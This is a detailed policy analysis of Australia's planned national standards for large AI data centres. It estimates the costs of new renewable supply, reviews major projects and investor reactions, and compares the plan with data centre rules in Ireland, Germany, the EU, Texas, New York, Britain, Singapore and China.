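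At the construction costs Allens gives, investment at the lower forecast would pay for about 2.1 GW of new capacity. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) gives a similar increase, from 1.6 GW now to 3.9 GW by 2030. Allens puts the pipeline at 14.8 GW, so only about a sixth of it would be running by then. The standards could therefore deter many speculative projects without changing how much capacity developers build.

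### The main projects

| Project | Size | Reported sum | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirTrunk SYD3, western Sydney | Over 400 MW | A$4.25 billion loan | Has a builder and finance; due mid-2028 |
| AirTrunk's larger western Sydney proposal | Over 1,000 MW | A$5 billion | Proposal |
| NextDC, western Sydney, with OpenAI as first customer | Not reported | A$7 billion | Proposal |
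| Western Downs Digital Park, Queensland, with Anthropic as tenant | 1,440 MW of computing | A$32 billion | Has federal clearance; Queensland has paused the council's decision |
| Keppel, Gippsland, Victoria | 720 MW | Not reported | Proposal |
| Skylab, Cooke Plains, South Australia | 1,200 MW | Not reported | Proposal |
| Macquarie Data Centres, northern Sydney | 200 MW | A$240 million for land | Company owns the site |

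SYD3 is the most certain of these. Quirke (2026) reports in *Bouygues to build €1.2bn data centre in Sydney* that AirTrunk, which belongs to the American investment firm Blackstone, awarded a €1.2 billion contract in August to expand the site. In October, 32 financial institutions backed the loan, according to Tjaardstra (2026) in *AirTrunk taps green loan for Sydney data centre campus buildout*. In *Blackstone’s AirTrunk seeks $3bn loan for one Sydney data centre*, Stanciuc (2026) puts the site's capacity at more than 400 MW, which would make it at least twice the size of the example facility. Telecompaper's *Macquarie Data Centres acquires Sydney site for 200MW AI-focused campus* describes a campus that would be the same size as the example facility, but Macquarie has so far announced only the land purchase and its plans.

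The announced sums are hard to compare. A$5 billion for AirTrunk's larger proposal is less than A$5 million per megawatt, at most a third of what Allens says an AI data centre costs to build. It probably covers only the first stages. The Western Downs sum works out at A$22 million per megawatt of computing. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* gives that site's size as 2.16 GW, which probably includes cooling and spare capacity.

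Customer contracts are better evidence of demand than announcements. Allens reports that the operator CDC recently signed a 555 MW contract, the largest in Australian history. The previous record, set in April, was 250 MW. The big cloud companies have also made broad promises that are harder to trace to particular buildings. Amazon said in 2025 that it would spend A$20 billion in Australia over five years. Information Age reports that Google paused a A$20 billion AI and data centre hub in 2025, well before the government proposed any mandatory standards.

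### What new power would cost the example facility

Allens puts the construction cost of a 100 MW AI data centre at A$1.5 billion to A$2.0 billion, so the 200 MW example facility would cost A$3 billion to A$4 billion. This almost certainly excludes the computers, though the report doesn't specify. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2025 that its products account for about US$35 billion of the US$50 billion to US$60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At that rate, the example facility's computing equipment would cost about A$10 billion, roughly three times as much as the building.

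The table adds the cost of the power plants, using the quantities worked out earlier for a site at 80% use. It assumes that solar costs A$1.5 million per megawatt and wind A$3.3 million, roughly in line with recent editions of CSIRO's GenCost report, and that batteries cost A$400,000 per megawatt-hour. The battery figure may be too high because battery prices have been falling quickly. The percentages use a mid-range building cost of A$3.5 billion.

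| New supply | Capital cost | Share of building cost | Share of building and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 MW of solar | A$0.96 billion | 27% | 7% |
| The same solar and a four-hour battery | A$1.22 billion | 35% | 9% |
| 320 MW of solar, 229 MW of wind and a four-hour battery | A$1.49 billion | 43% | 11% |
| 706 MW of solar and a battery for the whole night | A$1.96 billion | 56% | 15% |

A developer that had to raise this money itself would need over a quarter more capital than for the building alone, and possibly over half more. But power plants earn money, so the burden would be much smaller than their capital cost. Most developers would instead sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output, and an energy company would raise the capital.

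Suppose the facility agrees to pay A$85 per megawatt-hour for the output of the wind and solar farms in the third row. It resells that output to the market for an average of A$60, because solar farms produce most when power is cheap. The loss is A$25 per megawatt-hour, or A$35 million a year. Renting the battery might cost another A$24 million a year, though trading could recover perhaps half of that. Together, these net costs of about A$47 million a year would raise a A$140 million electricity bill by a third.

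This estimate depends heavily on the market price. If more solar power pushes the average down to A$40, the loss on the wind and solar contract rises to A$63 million a year. If the average climbs to A$85, the contract costs nothing, and above that the data centre makes a profit. Buying certificates each year, as the AEMC recommends, would avoid this long-term exposure to the market price. The facility would pay A$28 million a year for certificates at A$20 each, plus the cost of firming, but would have no protection if certificate prices rose.

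Owning the plants would probably cost more than signing contracts. If data centre investors want a 10% return on money that an energy company would invest for 7%, ownership adds roughly A$45 million in the first year. A company might still prefer ownership so that it can control the construction schedule.

The A$47 million would matter much more to a landlord than to a company that owns the computers. Repaying a A$3.5 billion building over 20 years at 7% takes about A$330 million a year, so new power would add 14% to that. Computers worth A$10 billion that last five years cost another A$2.4 billion a year. For a company that pays for the building, the computers and the electricity, new power would add less than 2%. A landlord should therefore have little trouble if it can pass the cost on to such a tenant, but it could lose much of its profit if its rents are fixed.

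The wording of the duty therefore matters to investors. White & Case's *Australian AI update*, a law firm's note to developers, points out that Albanese spoke of both underwriting new supply and building it, and that "build" is the stronger word. The firm expects contracts that get new plants built to meet the duty, but not contracts with existing plants. It also advises landlords and tenants to specify in their leases who pays.

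### Delay could cost more than the power

If each chip earns A$3 an hour, as assumed earlier, the example facility's computers earn about A$2.8 billion a year. A one-month delay would lose about A$230 million in rent, as much as the energy duty would cost over five years. The loss is smaller if the company has not yet bought the chips. Even for a landlord, two months of repayments on an empty building would cost more than a year of the duty.

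Allens calls it unrealistic to expect data centres to bring their own generation from the first day, because power plants usually take years longer to build. A law requiring new plants to be running before a site opened could delay the site by several years. If a signed contract were enough, the site could open almost as soon as it would without the requirement, but other customers would face the higher prices behind the A$40 billion estimate that Williamson reported.

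The middle course would let a site open once its power projects have finance, planning approval and a fixed completion date. Data centre developers would then compete for the most advanced projects. This could raise contract prices for the first few years, but it would also reward energy companies that had already done the slow work of finding land and getting approval.

### Who could comply most easily, and where

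Lenders to wind and solar farms prefer contracts of 10 to 15 years. Amazon can sign these, but a start-up that rents chips to AI companies may not be able to, especially if its own customers sign up for only two or three years. Such start-ups, often called neoclouds, account for a growing share of the money coming into Australian AI infrastructure, according to CEDA's *The Office of AI and the shape of Australia's data centre future*. A strict duty to sign long contracts would therefore favour the largest technology companies and the landlords they rent from.

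Smaller operators could get around this by buying certificates or sharing a contract. Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia* suggests the government could match data centres with renewable projects that already have federal support. This would help small operators, though some of those projects might go ahead anyway.

The standards might also affect where companies build. CEDA, an economic policy organisation, argues that companies choose AI sites mainly by how quickly they can get power, network capacity, fibre and approvals, and that cheap land is worth little if the grid connection takes years longer. Keppel, a Singaporean asset manager, chose a site near the former Hazelwood coal power station in Victoria, where large power lines already exist. A duty to buy renewable power from the same state would give some advantage to states with many approved wind and solar farms. If operators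 could buy from anywhere, the duty would have little effect on location.

Albanese offered faster approvals to developers that meet the standards. This may be worth less than it sounds, because the states already approve many data centres quickly. Mallesons reports that a New South Wales authority approved 15 data centre projects in March 2026, and that Victoria approved an A$1 billion project in 75 days. The federal government could offer more by extending foreign investment approvals for developers that meet the standards, which would cost taxpayers almost nothing. A data centre that counts as a national security business generally has only 12 months after approval to begin operating, or 24 if the treasurer agrees, and construction often takes longer.

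### The case for lighter rules

Business groups argue that data centre companies can choose between countries. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, said on the day of Albanese's speech that AirTrunk had just committed A$42 billion to data centres in India. In the council's *Doorstop at the University of Sydney*, he proposed giving priority to projects that bring new electricity generation or save water, instead of making either compulsory. Under his proposal, a developer that couldn't find a suitable wind farm could still build, but would wait longer for approval.

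The India example is weak evidence about the standards, because AirTrunk made that commitment before Albanese announced them and has since borrowed A$4.25 billion for Sydney. Priority is close to what the voluntary Expectations already offered, and it would leave other customers exposed to higher power prices whenever a developer was willing to wait. But Black has a good point about foreign competition, because companies can train AI models in many countries. Training sites are therefore the most likely to move if Australian rules become too slow or expensive.

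In its October submission to the government's consultation, the Business Council asked for national consistency but opposed a separate federal approval process. It wanted states and councils to keep assessing projects, with a single entry point to coordinate them, according to The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026). These requests are compatible if the federal law sets the duties and a regulator checks compliance each year without issuing its own permit.

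The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected more strongly to rules about the source of power. It told a Senate inquiry that blanket restrictions and moratoriums would send investment overseas without solving energy or water problems, according to Michael West Media's *Blanket bans on AI could cause ‘data centre panic’* (2026). The federal opposition also wants rules that are neutral between power sources. Their case is strongest where a developer can get gas power several years before enough wind and solar, and where the extra supply would keep prices down in the meantime. It is weaker where developers must wait five years for a gas turbine, the delay Ayres cited in August.

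A report commissioned by Data Centres Australia, which Information Age covered in August, found that Australia was the best place in the Asia-Pacific to supply AI computing sustainably. Large technology companies are under pressure to cut emissions from the electricity they buy, and few countries in the region can offer low-emission power at scale. This argument supports the renewables rule, perhaps more than Data Centres Australia intends, because if customers choose Australia for its clean power, a rule requiring it should not drive many of them away.

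### The case that firm rules help investment

The federal government also wants the investment. In its consultation paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet writes that "we cannot afford to forgo data centre investment" and promises that national standards will give industry more certainty. Victoria's minister for AI, Anthony Carbines, argues in the Victorian Government's plan that investors need clarity and predictability. Data centre companies spent A$5.8 billion on capital works in Victoria last year.

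Lawyers who advise investors partly agree. Mallesons says investors value predictability as much as speed, and Allens says investors have plenty of money but little certainty about when they can get power and approvals. A known cost of A$47 million a year is easier to finance than a possible cost of unknown size. But this argument supports clear rules, which Australia does not yet have. In July, White & Case told clients that the requirement for new renewables was "politically locked in", but six weeks later the National Cabinet communiqué left out the word "renewable".

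Renewable energy companies expect the standards to bring them customers. Allens reports that wholesale electricity prices flattened in the first half of 2026, as favourable weather and new batteries smoothed out the peaks. It says this has made investors less willing to finance new plants. Long contracts with data centres could restore some of that confidence. If all 2.3 GW of forecast growth to 2030 ran at 80% of capacity and matched its use with the mix of wind and solar in the table, developers would have to build about A$14 billion of new plants. At 50% of capacity, the figure would be about A$9 billion. Some of those plants would have been built anyway, so the standards would add less investment than these figures.

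Industry, unions and environmental groups jointly called for this kind of rule in the Clean Energy Council's *data centre rush must power itself says industry, unions and environment groups*. Mr Buckley, a speaker for the signatories, wanted approval to require a new long-term contract for firmed renewable power. This condition would be hardest on the smaller operators that can't sign long contracts.

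### Calls for a pause

Some critics want approvals to stop until the law is ready. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs the Senate inquiry into AI data centres, called in July for a pause on approving and building very large ones. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW, wanted at least a halt to new approvals. Greenpeace Australia Pacific proposed a moratorium on both approvals and construction, according to Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026). Local councils have since urged governments to halt developments ahead of the national standards, according to Information Age's *Councils push for data centre pause amid 'significant concerns'* (2026).

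Supporters of a pause argue that if the law exempts sites that already have approval or a grid connection, every month of consultation gives developers more time to avoid the standards. They say a pause would remove that advantage and put pressure on the government to finish the bill.

It would also stop projects that were ready to meet the standards. The government could get much of the same benefit by announcing a cut-off date now and applying the law to every large site that connects after it. Developers could keep working, knowing that hurrying an application would not exempt them. This would be tougher than the AEMC's advice, which would exclude sites that connect before the rules start.

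The Australian Conservation Foundation focuses on the terms of approval and proposes a duty to build renewable plants. Taken literally, this would mean raising A$1.49 billion for the example facility's wind, solar and battery package, while a contract could get the same plants built for almost no upfront capital. The foundation's aim would be easier to finance if contracts with new plants counted towards the duty.

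David Pocock, an independent senator, has proposed a 5% levy on data centres because he thinks communities get too little in return for hosting them. The Parliamentary Budget Office, which costs policies for members of parliament, estimated that the levy would raise A$500 million by 2030. It could pay for local services or lower power bills, but it would not by itself add electricity to the grid.

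### What companies have done since July

Companies have continued to make large commitments since Albanese's speech, including AirTrunk's contract and loan. However, SYD3 was already well advanced and may not have to meet the standards, so lenders' support for it is weak evidence of how they would treat a new site.

Anthropic's lease at Western Downs is more useful evidence. The company signed in September, after National Cabinet had endorsed mandatory standards, and the first stage is not due to open until 2027. It therefore knew that a national energy rule was likely. But Queensland was resisting that rule, the final terms were unknown, and a lease can contain conditions that let a tenant leave. The signing shows that the prospect of standards did not stop one very large customer, though that customer might not accept every version of them.

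Several other projects have run into trouble, mainly because of local opposition. In September the property company Goodman dropped a A$1.2 billion Sydney data centre after residents fought it, Constantin reported. That month, residents of Maribyrnong in Melbourne parked their cars in front of construction vehicles and refilled trenches for a high-voltage power line, 张 reported. The line was to supply M3, a major site of the listed operator NextDC. The network company, Jemena, stopped work and did not expect to resume before February 2027.

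NextDC told investors about the delay on 21 October, and its shares fell 42%. *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company paused every new project and land purchase "for the foreseeable future". It also cut planned capital spending for the year to June 2027 from A$5.25–5.75 billion to A$4.5–5.0 billion. Its chief executive, Craig Scroggie, said the company would stop work on any site without an existing customer commitment. It is unclear how this affects the A$7 billion site that OpenAI has agreed to use.

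The largest setback came from Queensland's state government. On 27 November, two days after the Western Downs project passed its federal environmental check, the government ordered the local council to delay its decision for 60 business days. It cited the project's possible effects on electricity supply and water security, according to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026). A petition against the project had gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August. Queensland is also preparing rules that would move approvals from councils to the state and require developers to show community support.

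The state that objected most strongly to federal control has held up the country's largest proposal over two issues the national standards are meant to cover. The local group that welcomed the pause complained that no government had specific legislation to deal with the project's impacts. Clear national rules on power and water might have answered some of its concerns. They would have done less for the residents of Maribyrnong, who objected to a power line in their streets and would probably still object if the developer paid the full cost of the connection.

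The Business Council told the consultation that developers already engage with communities early enough to inform planning. Events at Maribyrnong and Western Downs suggest this is not always true, or that early engagement is not always enough. For investors, a national duty to consult could be worth its cost if it prevented even one delay like NextDC's.

The developer Skylab has enlarged its proposed South Australian data centre by half, to 1.2 GW, and added a gas plant of up to 840 MW, according to w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW*. If it ran all the time, the plant could supply 70% of the site's full capacity. This would be hard to reconcile with a strict renewables requirement unless the plant ran only as backup or Skylab also paid for enough wind and solar elsewhere. The plan suggests that Skylab either expects the final rule to allow gas or is willing to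 risk that it won't.

The planned standards are not among the reported reasons for these delays and cancellations. This is some evidence against the claim that the standards are already driving investment away, but the sample is small and companies rarely announce projects they decided not to propose. Investors may also be waiting to see the bill, so a clearer effect could appear once they know the final cost.

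Amazon has voluntarily put an estimated A$2.8 billion into Australian renewable projects since 2020, according to *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, published by Austrade, the government's investment promotion agency. In 2026 Amazon announced nine more wind, solar, battery and hybrid projects totalling 430 MW. If all of that were wind and solar running at 30% of capacity on average, it would produce 1.1 TWh a year, about four-fifths of what the example facility needs. The largest companies can afford to buy new renewable power on this scale. A compulsory duty would test smaller operators, which have given less proof that they can afford it.

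### The fall in AI shares

Australian data centre companies would probably have found it harder to raise money in late 2026 even without the standards. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the midterm election results would slow data centre construction in the US. Australian energy rules had no obvious part in the fall.

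NextDC's collapse came two weeks before the November fall, straight after the company disclosed the power delay, so the fall can't explain it. But the company already had financial problems. Eight days before the announcement, Goldman Sachs analysts had warned that it might be more than A$1 billion short of the money it needed, and called funding the industry's real "handbrake".

A rise in the cost of finance could easily outweigh the energy duty. One extra percentage point of interest on the example facility's A$13.5 billion of buildings and computers would cost A$135 million in the first year, nearly three times the estimated A$47 million for new power and firming. If investment falls in 2027, the standards will be only one possible cause. Comparing the share prices of Australian data centre companies with those of similar companies overseas would help to separate the effect of the standards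 from that of finance costs, especially around 15 July, 26 August and 18 September 2026. Governments released the main news about the standards on those dates, before the November sell-off. Checking whether companies cut their spending everywhere or only in Australia would also help.

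## How the plan compares with other countries' rules

In his July speech, Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring the location, energy use and water use of large data centres into "a single, national framework". Australia has not yet passed the law. Several governments already regulate one or two of these subjects, and Singapore and China come close to covering all three.

The table compares the Australian proposal with rules elsewhere as they stood in late 2026. A dash means the rule has no specific requirement on that subject.

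| Place | Size threshold | New supply | Matching period | Load cuts | Grid costs | Water | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 30 MW (reported) | At least as much energy as the site takes, plus firming | Undecided | Promised, no amount given | Full share of connection | Minimise use; pay for extra infrastructure | No; bill due in early 2027 |
| Ireland | 1 MVA, with different rules from 10 MVA | Nearby capacity equal to maximum demand; new renewables for 80% of use | One year | Grid access shrinks if the site's plant underperforms | Usual network charges | – | Yes, but under court challenge |
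| Germany | 0.3 MW | None; 100% renewable from 2027, but old plants count | One year | – | – | – | Yes; the government plans to loosen it |
| European Union | 0.5 MW | – | – | – | – | Annual reporting | Yes; rating scheme planned |
| Texas | 75 MW for most duties | – | – | Compulsory in emergencies | Share of connection costs, plus security | – | Yes; some detailed rules unfinished |
| New York | 50 MW | – | – | – | Possible grid fund | Under review | Yes, as a pause on permits |
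| Britain | 40 MW | – | – | – | Refundable commitment of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW | – | No; proposal |
| Singapore | Government allocates capacity | Green energy for at least half the site's power | Depends on the bid | – | – | Part of a required building certificate | Yes, through competitive rounds |

A megavolt-ampere (MVA) is the unit engineers use to size grid connections. For a data centre, one MVA is roughly equal to one megawatt.

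### Efficiency rules in Germany and the European Union

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 covers data centres of 300 kilowatts or more, a hundredth of the reported Australian threshold. A site that opens after June 2026 must reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 within two years. PUE is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity used for computing. Older sites must reach 1.3 by July 2030. The New South Wales guidelines allow 1.25 or 1.3 for new sites. If the example facility improved from 1.25 to 1.2, it would save about 56,000 MWh a year, or 4% of its electricity.

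German operators must also match half of their annual electricity use with renewable power now, and all of it from 2027. Power from existing plants counts, so an operator can comply by buying certificates from a hydroelectric dam built decades ago. Ireland's target is only 80%, but the plants must be new. The example facility would need 1.12 TWh a year of new renewable power in Ireland and possibly none in Germany.

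The largest fine under the German act is €100,000, which is very little for a site that spends more than A$100 million a year on electricity. The act's numbers may not last, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut it back to what European Union law requires.

The EU mainly requires disclosure. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation make data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report every year on their electricity use, renewable share, waste heat and water, including how much of the water is drinkable. The European Commission plans to use this information to rate data centres. The EU's water rules are the most detailed in the table, but they set no limit, so a site could report very high water use and still comply. The European database publishes only totals and averages, so residents can't look up their local data centre's water use there.

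### Texas has rules for cutting demand

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, from a peak of 86 GW in 2024. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the law's connection standards apply to new or expanded sites above 75 MW, unless the state's utility commission chooses a lower threshold.

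In Texas, a developer must contribute to the cost of its connection, pay at least US$100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land and provide financial security. It must also disclose any similar request in the state that could lead it to withdraw this one. A similar disclosure rule in Australia would help AEMO identify duplicate applications, but it would have to cover every state in the National Electricity Market, because a developer can apply in both Sydney and Melbourne for the same customer.

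The Texas rules for cutting demand are more specific than anything the Australian Government has proposed. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can have utilities order large sites with backup generators to run those generators or reduce demand. Most large users that connect to the transmission network after 2025 must also have a way for the utility to cut their power during load shedding. The law also creates a voluntary program, according to Utility Dive, in which ERCOT would pay sites of 75 MW or more to reduce demand after at least 24 hours' notice. Sites that already cut demand when wholesale prices rise can't join, so ERCOT doesn't pay them for reductions they would have made anyway.

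The law also ordered a review of how Texas charges for transmission. A large user's charge depends on how much power it draws when demand on the grid peaks in each of four summer months. A data centre that predicts those peaks and switches to its own generators can avoid much of the charge, even if it uses the network heavily the rest of the year. Australian network companies could have the same problem if they based data centres' charges on power use in only a few hours.

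The detailed Texas rules have changed repeatedly. In March 2026 the commission proposed that developers provide security of US$50,000 per megawatt, or US$10 million for a 200 MW site. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that a developer that withdrew would cover the utility's costs from this security, then lose 80% of the remainder. If those costs were US$4 million, the developer would get back US$1.2 million. In June the commission approved rules for the first batch of projects but lowered the non-refundable fees, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*.

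On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection process before any could go ahead, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Auditors are asking about water sources, cooling technology, on-site generation and community impact, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Senate Bill 6, which covers connections and emergencies, does not require data centres to save water or bring new supply. The audit suggests that the law did not settle the wider dispute, even in a state that had tried to attract the industry.

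Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December. State environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data centre permits by 18 November, according to Rains (2026) in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. An environmental permit is separate from a grid connection, so the resumed reviews do not mean that projects had passed the audit.

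### New York has paused permits while it writes standards

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued Executive Order 62 hours after Albanese's speech. It tells the state's environment department to stop processing most incomplete permit applications for new or expanded data centres of 50 MW or more. The order does not affect sites that are already running, so Pinsent Masons' *Australia data centres to become ‘net-generators’ under proposed reforms* is wrong to describe it as a one-year ban on the use of large data centres.

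The pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying how data centres affect the grid, water, air quality and nearby communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) adds that local permits can continue, and that sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. The state is also considering new water rules and a grid improvement fund paid for by data centre applicants.

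The state legislature passed a stricter bill in June. According to Davis Polk, it included a one-year moratorium for sites of 20 MW or more and new electricity and water price categories for large data centres. Hochul issued the order instead of acting on the bill.

New York's cut-off date is a useful example for Australia, which has not yet set one. Applications that were not complete on the day of New York's order had to wait, so developers gained nothing by rushing to complete them afterwards.

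### Britain wants developers to put money behind their requests

Britain's queue for grid connections looks much like Australia's. Requests for new demand grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation paper from the energy regulator Ofgem. About 315 data centre projects account for 73 GW of this, more than Great Britain's peak demand of 45 GW in 2025. In Australia, developers of 225 projects have asked for 67 GW.

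Ofgem proposes that data centres above 40 MW provide financial security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, from accepting a connection offer until they start drawing power. For the example facility, that is £47.5 million to £142.5 million. At roughly A$2 to the pound, the lower figure is about A$95 million, while New South Wales proposes a A$6 million bond for a site of that size.

The developer gets the money back if the project goes ahead as planned, so the real cost to a serious company is much smaller. If a bank charged 1.5% a year to guarantee £95 million, the middle of the range, the developer would pay about £1.4 million a year. But a start-up that can't get a bank guarantee might have to set aside the whole sum in cash. The fee could therefore remove some genuine projects as well as speculative ones.

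Developers would also have to meet milestones, including showing that they have a credible customer, have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and have enough money to build. A project that missed them could lose its place. The customer test directly addresses cases where several developers request power for the same AI company, which Australia's proposed register of sites would not catch.

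The British proposal would apply to projects already in the queue as well as new ones. Ofgem argues that the existing queue is too large to leave out, and the same argument applies in Australia. The proposal is carefully developed, but it has no results yet because Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026.

### Singapore and China come closest to covering all three subjects

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when it was running short of land and wanted to limit emissions. Since 2022 it has allocated new capacity through competitions. Four bidders won about 80 MW in the first. The second opened in December 2025 and offered at least 200 MW, so one site the size of the example facility could use all of it.

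Bidders in the second round had to propose green energy for at least half of their power and a PUE of 1.25 or lower. They also needed Singapore's top green building certificate for data centres, whose criteria include water use. The government can enforce these conditions easily because a company that doesn't win an allocation can't build. The government also controls most of the country's land, so in practice it decides on location, energy and water together.

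In 2022, China named eight national computing hubs to move some data centre work away from crowded eastern cities. A 2024 plan by central government agencies set a maximum PUE of 1.25 for new large data centres, or 1.2 in the hubs, and aimed for renewable power to supply more than 80% of electricity at new hub sites. A separate purchasing standard limits water use at data centres that serve government agencies.

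Singapore sets conditions for a few winning bidders, and China spreads its rules across several plans and standards, so neither is an exact precedent. Australia would probably be the first country to put general duties on location, energy and water for all large new data centres into one national law. But if a "framework" can also be a set of national plans or a government allocation process, Singapore and arguably China had one first.

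The location part is also the easiest to drop from the final bill. If the bill left location entirely to the states, Australia would have national energy and water rules but not the framework Albanese described. His claim makes more sense as a description of the political task, because Australia has to bring together nine governments, while Singapore has only one.

### Ireland's first limits on connections

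Ireland is the most useful comparison because its data centres grew early and its regulator has tried two approaches. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to CSO, Ireland's official statistics agency. Most operators want to build in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, where supply barely meets demand from existing homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups seek High Court review of fossil-fuel allowances for data centres* (2026).

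In November 2021 Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) directed grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if the electricity system could cope with it. They had to consider the data centre's location, whether it brought its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce demand. The CRU thought a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the criteria were strict enough to create one in practice, according to William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, did not expect to accept new data centres in the Dublin area until 2028.

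Mason Hayes & Curran's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy* describes the direction as a reactive measure meant for short-term use, but it stayed in place for four years. The table shows data centres' electricity use over that period, based on CSO meter data.

| Year | Data centre use | Increase on previous year | Share of all metered electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.03 TWh | 0.54 TWh | 11% |
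| 2021 | 4.01 TWh | 0.98 TWh | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.27 TWh | 1.26 TWh | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.34 TWh | 1.07 TWh | 21% |
| 2024 | 6.97 TWh | 0.63 TWh | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.66 TWh | 0.69 TWh | 23% |

Electricity use by Irish data centres rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, even though it was very hard to get a new connection near Dublin. The extra 3.65 TWh is about what two and a half of the example facilities would use, and it made up roughly four-fifths of all growth in Irish electricity use. The direction did not cancel existing connection agreements, so operators kept opening and filling sites that already had them.

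The limits probably had some effect after a delay. The yearly increase in Irish data centre demand was nearly half as large in 2024 and 2025 as in 2022. Demand grew by 10% in 2025, compared with 17% worldwide. But we can't be sure how much of the slowdown the limits caused, because operators may also have been short of customers, equipment or planning permission.

If Australia's standards exempt every project that already has a connection agreement, a similar delay is likely. AEMO forecasts that data centres will use 13% of the eastern grid's electricity in 2036, close to the share in Ireland when its regulator intervened. Australia therefore has more time than Ireland did, provided its rules cover the projects included in that forecast.

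### The rule that replaced them

The CRU's current policy, published in December 2025, replaced the broad regional approach with specific conditions. Data centres that meet them have a clearer route to a connection (Arthur Cox, *New Connection Policy for Data Centres in Ireland*, 2025).

A data centre of 10 MVA or more must provide generation or storage, on site or electrically close to it, that matches the most power it can draw from the grid. The plant must be dispatchable, meaning its operator can call on it when needed. It must also have its own connection and sell into the wholesale market. Sites between 1 and 10 MVA must match their full capacity with their own generating unit. Smaller sites are exempt.

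Within six years of first drawing power, each data centre must also match at least 80% of its annual electricity use with new renewable electricity generated in the Republic of Ireland. The developer must show a credible plan when it applies and report on its progress each year.

For the example facility, 80% of annual use is 1,121,280 MWh, which would take 366 MW of wind at the 35% capacity factor used earlier for Australian wind farms. Matching all of its use would take 457 MW. Wind farms that have ever had a contract under an Irish renewable support scheme don't count unless the owner has fully rebuilt them. This is stricter than the AEMC's proposal, which would count projects that already have a federal revenue guarantee. Ireland requires a smaller share than Albanese's "at least as much", but its rule is more likely to add plants that nobody would otherwise have built.

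The capacity duty is much tougher than annual matching, because it requires 200 MW of backup near the site as well as the wind farm. The regulator also "de-rates" each plant, counting only the part of its capacity that the grid can rely on in a shortage. If it counted 90% of a gas turbine's capacity and half of a four-hour battery's, the example facility would need 222 MW of gas or a 400 MW battery. The turbine would cost A$333 million, assuming A$1.5 million per megawatt, and the battery would cost A$640 million at the price used earlier. Renewable plants can reduce this requirement only slightly, because the grid can't rely on much wind power during a calm week.

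The developer can't use the site's full grid capacity until the backup plant is running. If the plant later becomes unreliable, the grid company will reduce how much power the site may draw. This is close to the staged release of grid capacity that would suit Australia, and the grid company can enforce it without going to court. A plant with tight limits on its running hours doesn't qualify, which would rule out many emergency diesel generators.

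Ireland exempts data centres that comply with its rules from the compulsory demand cuts that apply to other very large users. Texas can order cuts regardless of what supply a data centre has arranged. The AEMC's model is closer to Ireland's, since only sites with too few firm contracts would lose power early. The Irish exemption is reasonable as long as the backup plant works when the grid is short of power. However, a single plant can fail, and the grid company can reduce the site's access only afterwards.

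The Irish policy sets no water requirements. On location, it requires grid companies to consider whether the local network is already congested and to publish regular updates on where it has spare capacity. But the regulator thinks the government would be better placed to decide where data centres should go, through a national plan.

### What the rule could mean for emissions

Gas is the cheaper way to meet the capacity duty in the example, and developers may rely on it for six years before any renewable requirement applies. The Irish Times' *Environmental groups granted leave to challenge data centre policy* (2026) reports that a fifth of the electricity can still come from gas or oil after that.

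If the example facility ran entirely on gas at 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 3.4 million tonnes over the first six years. After that, at 20% gas, it would emit about 112,000 tonnes a year. These figures are close to a worst case, because the backup plant might not run all the time and the site would draw on the Irish grid, which has a lot of wind power.

Three environmental groups asked the High Court in March 2026 to review the policy. The court allowed the case to proceed in April, which means only that it found the case arguable. The groups argue that the policy breaches Irish and European law and would lock Ireland into expensive gas, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026).

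Ireland's regulator said in its decision that the country's climate law did not clearly allow it to make data centres cut or offset their emissions. A critic quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres, it's about data centres* replied that the same law requires the regulator to use its existing powers in a way that reduces emissions. Australia's parliament could avoid this dispute by putting the renewables duty in the act and clearly stating what the regulator may require.

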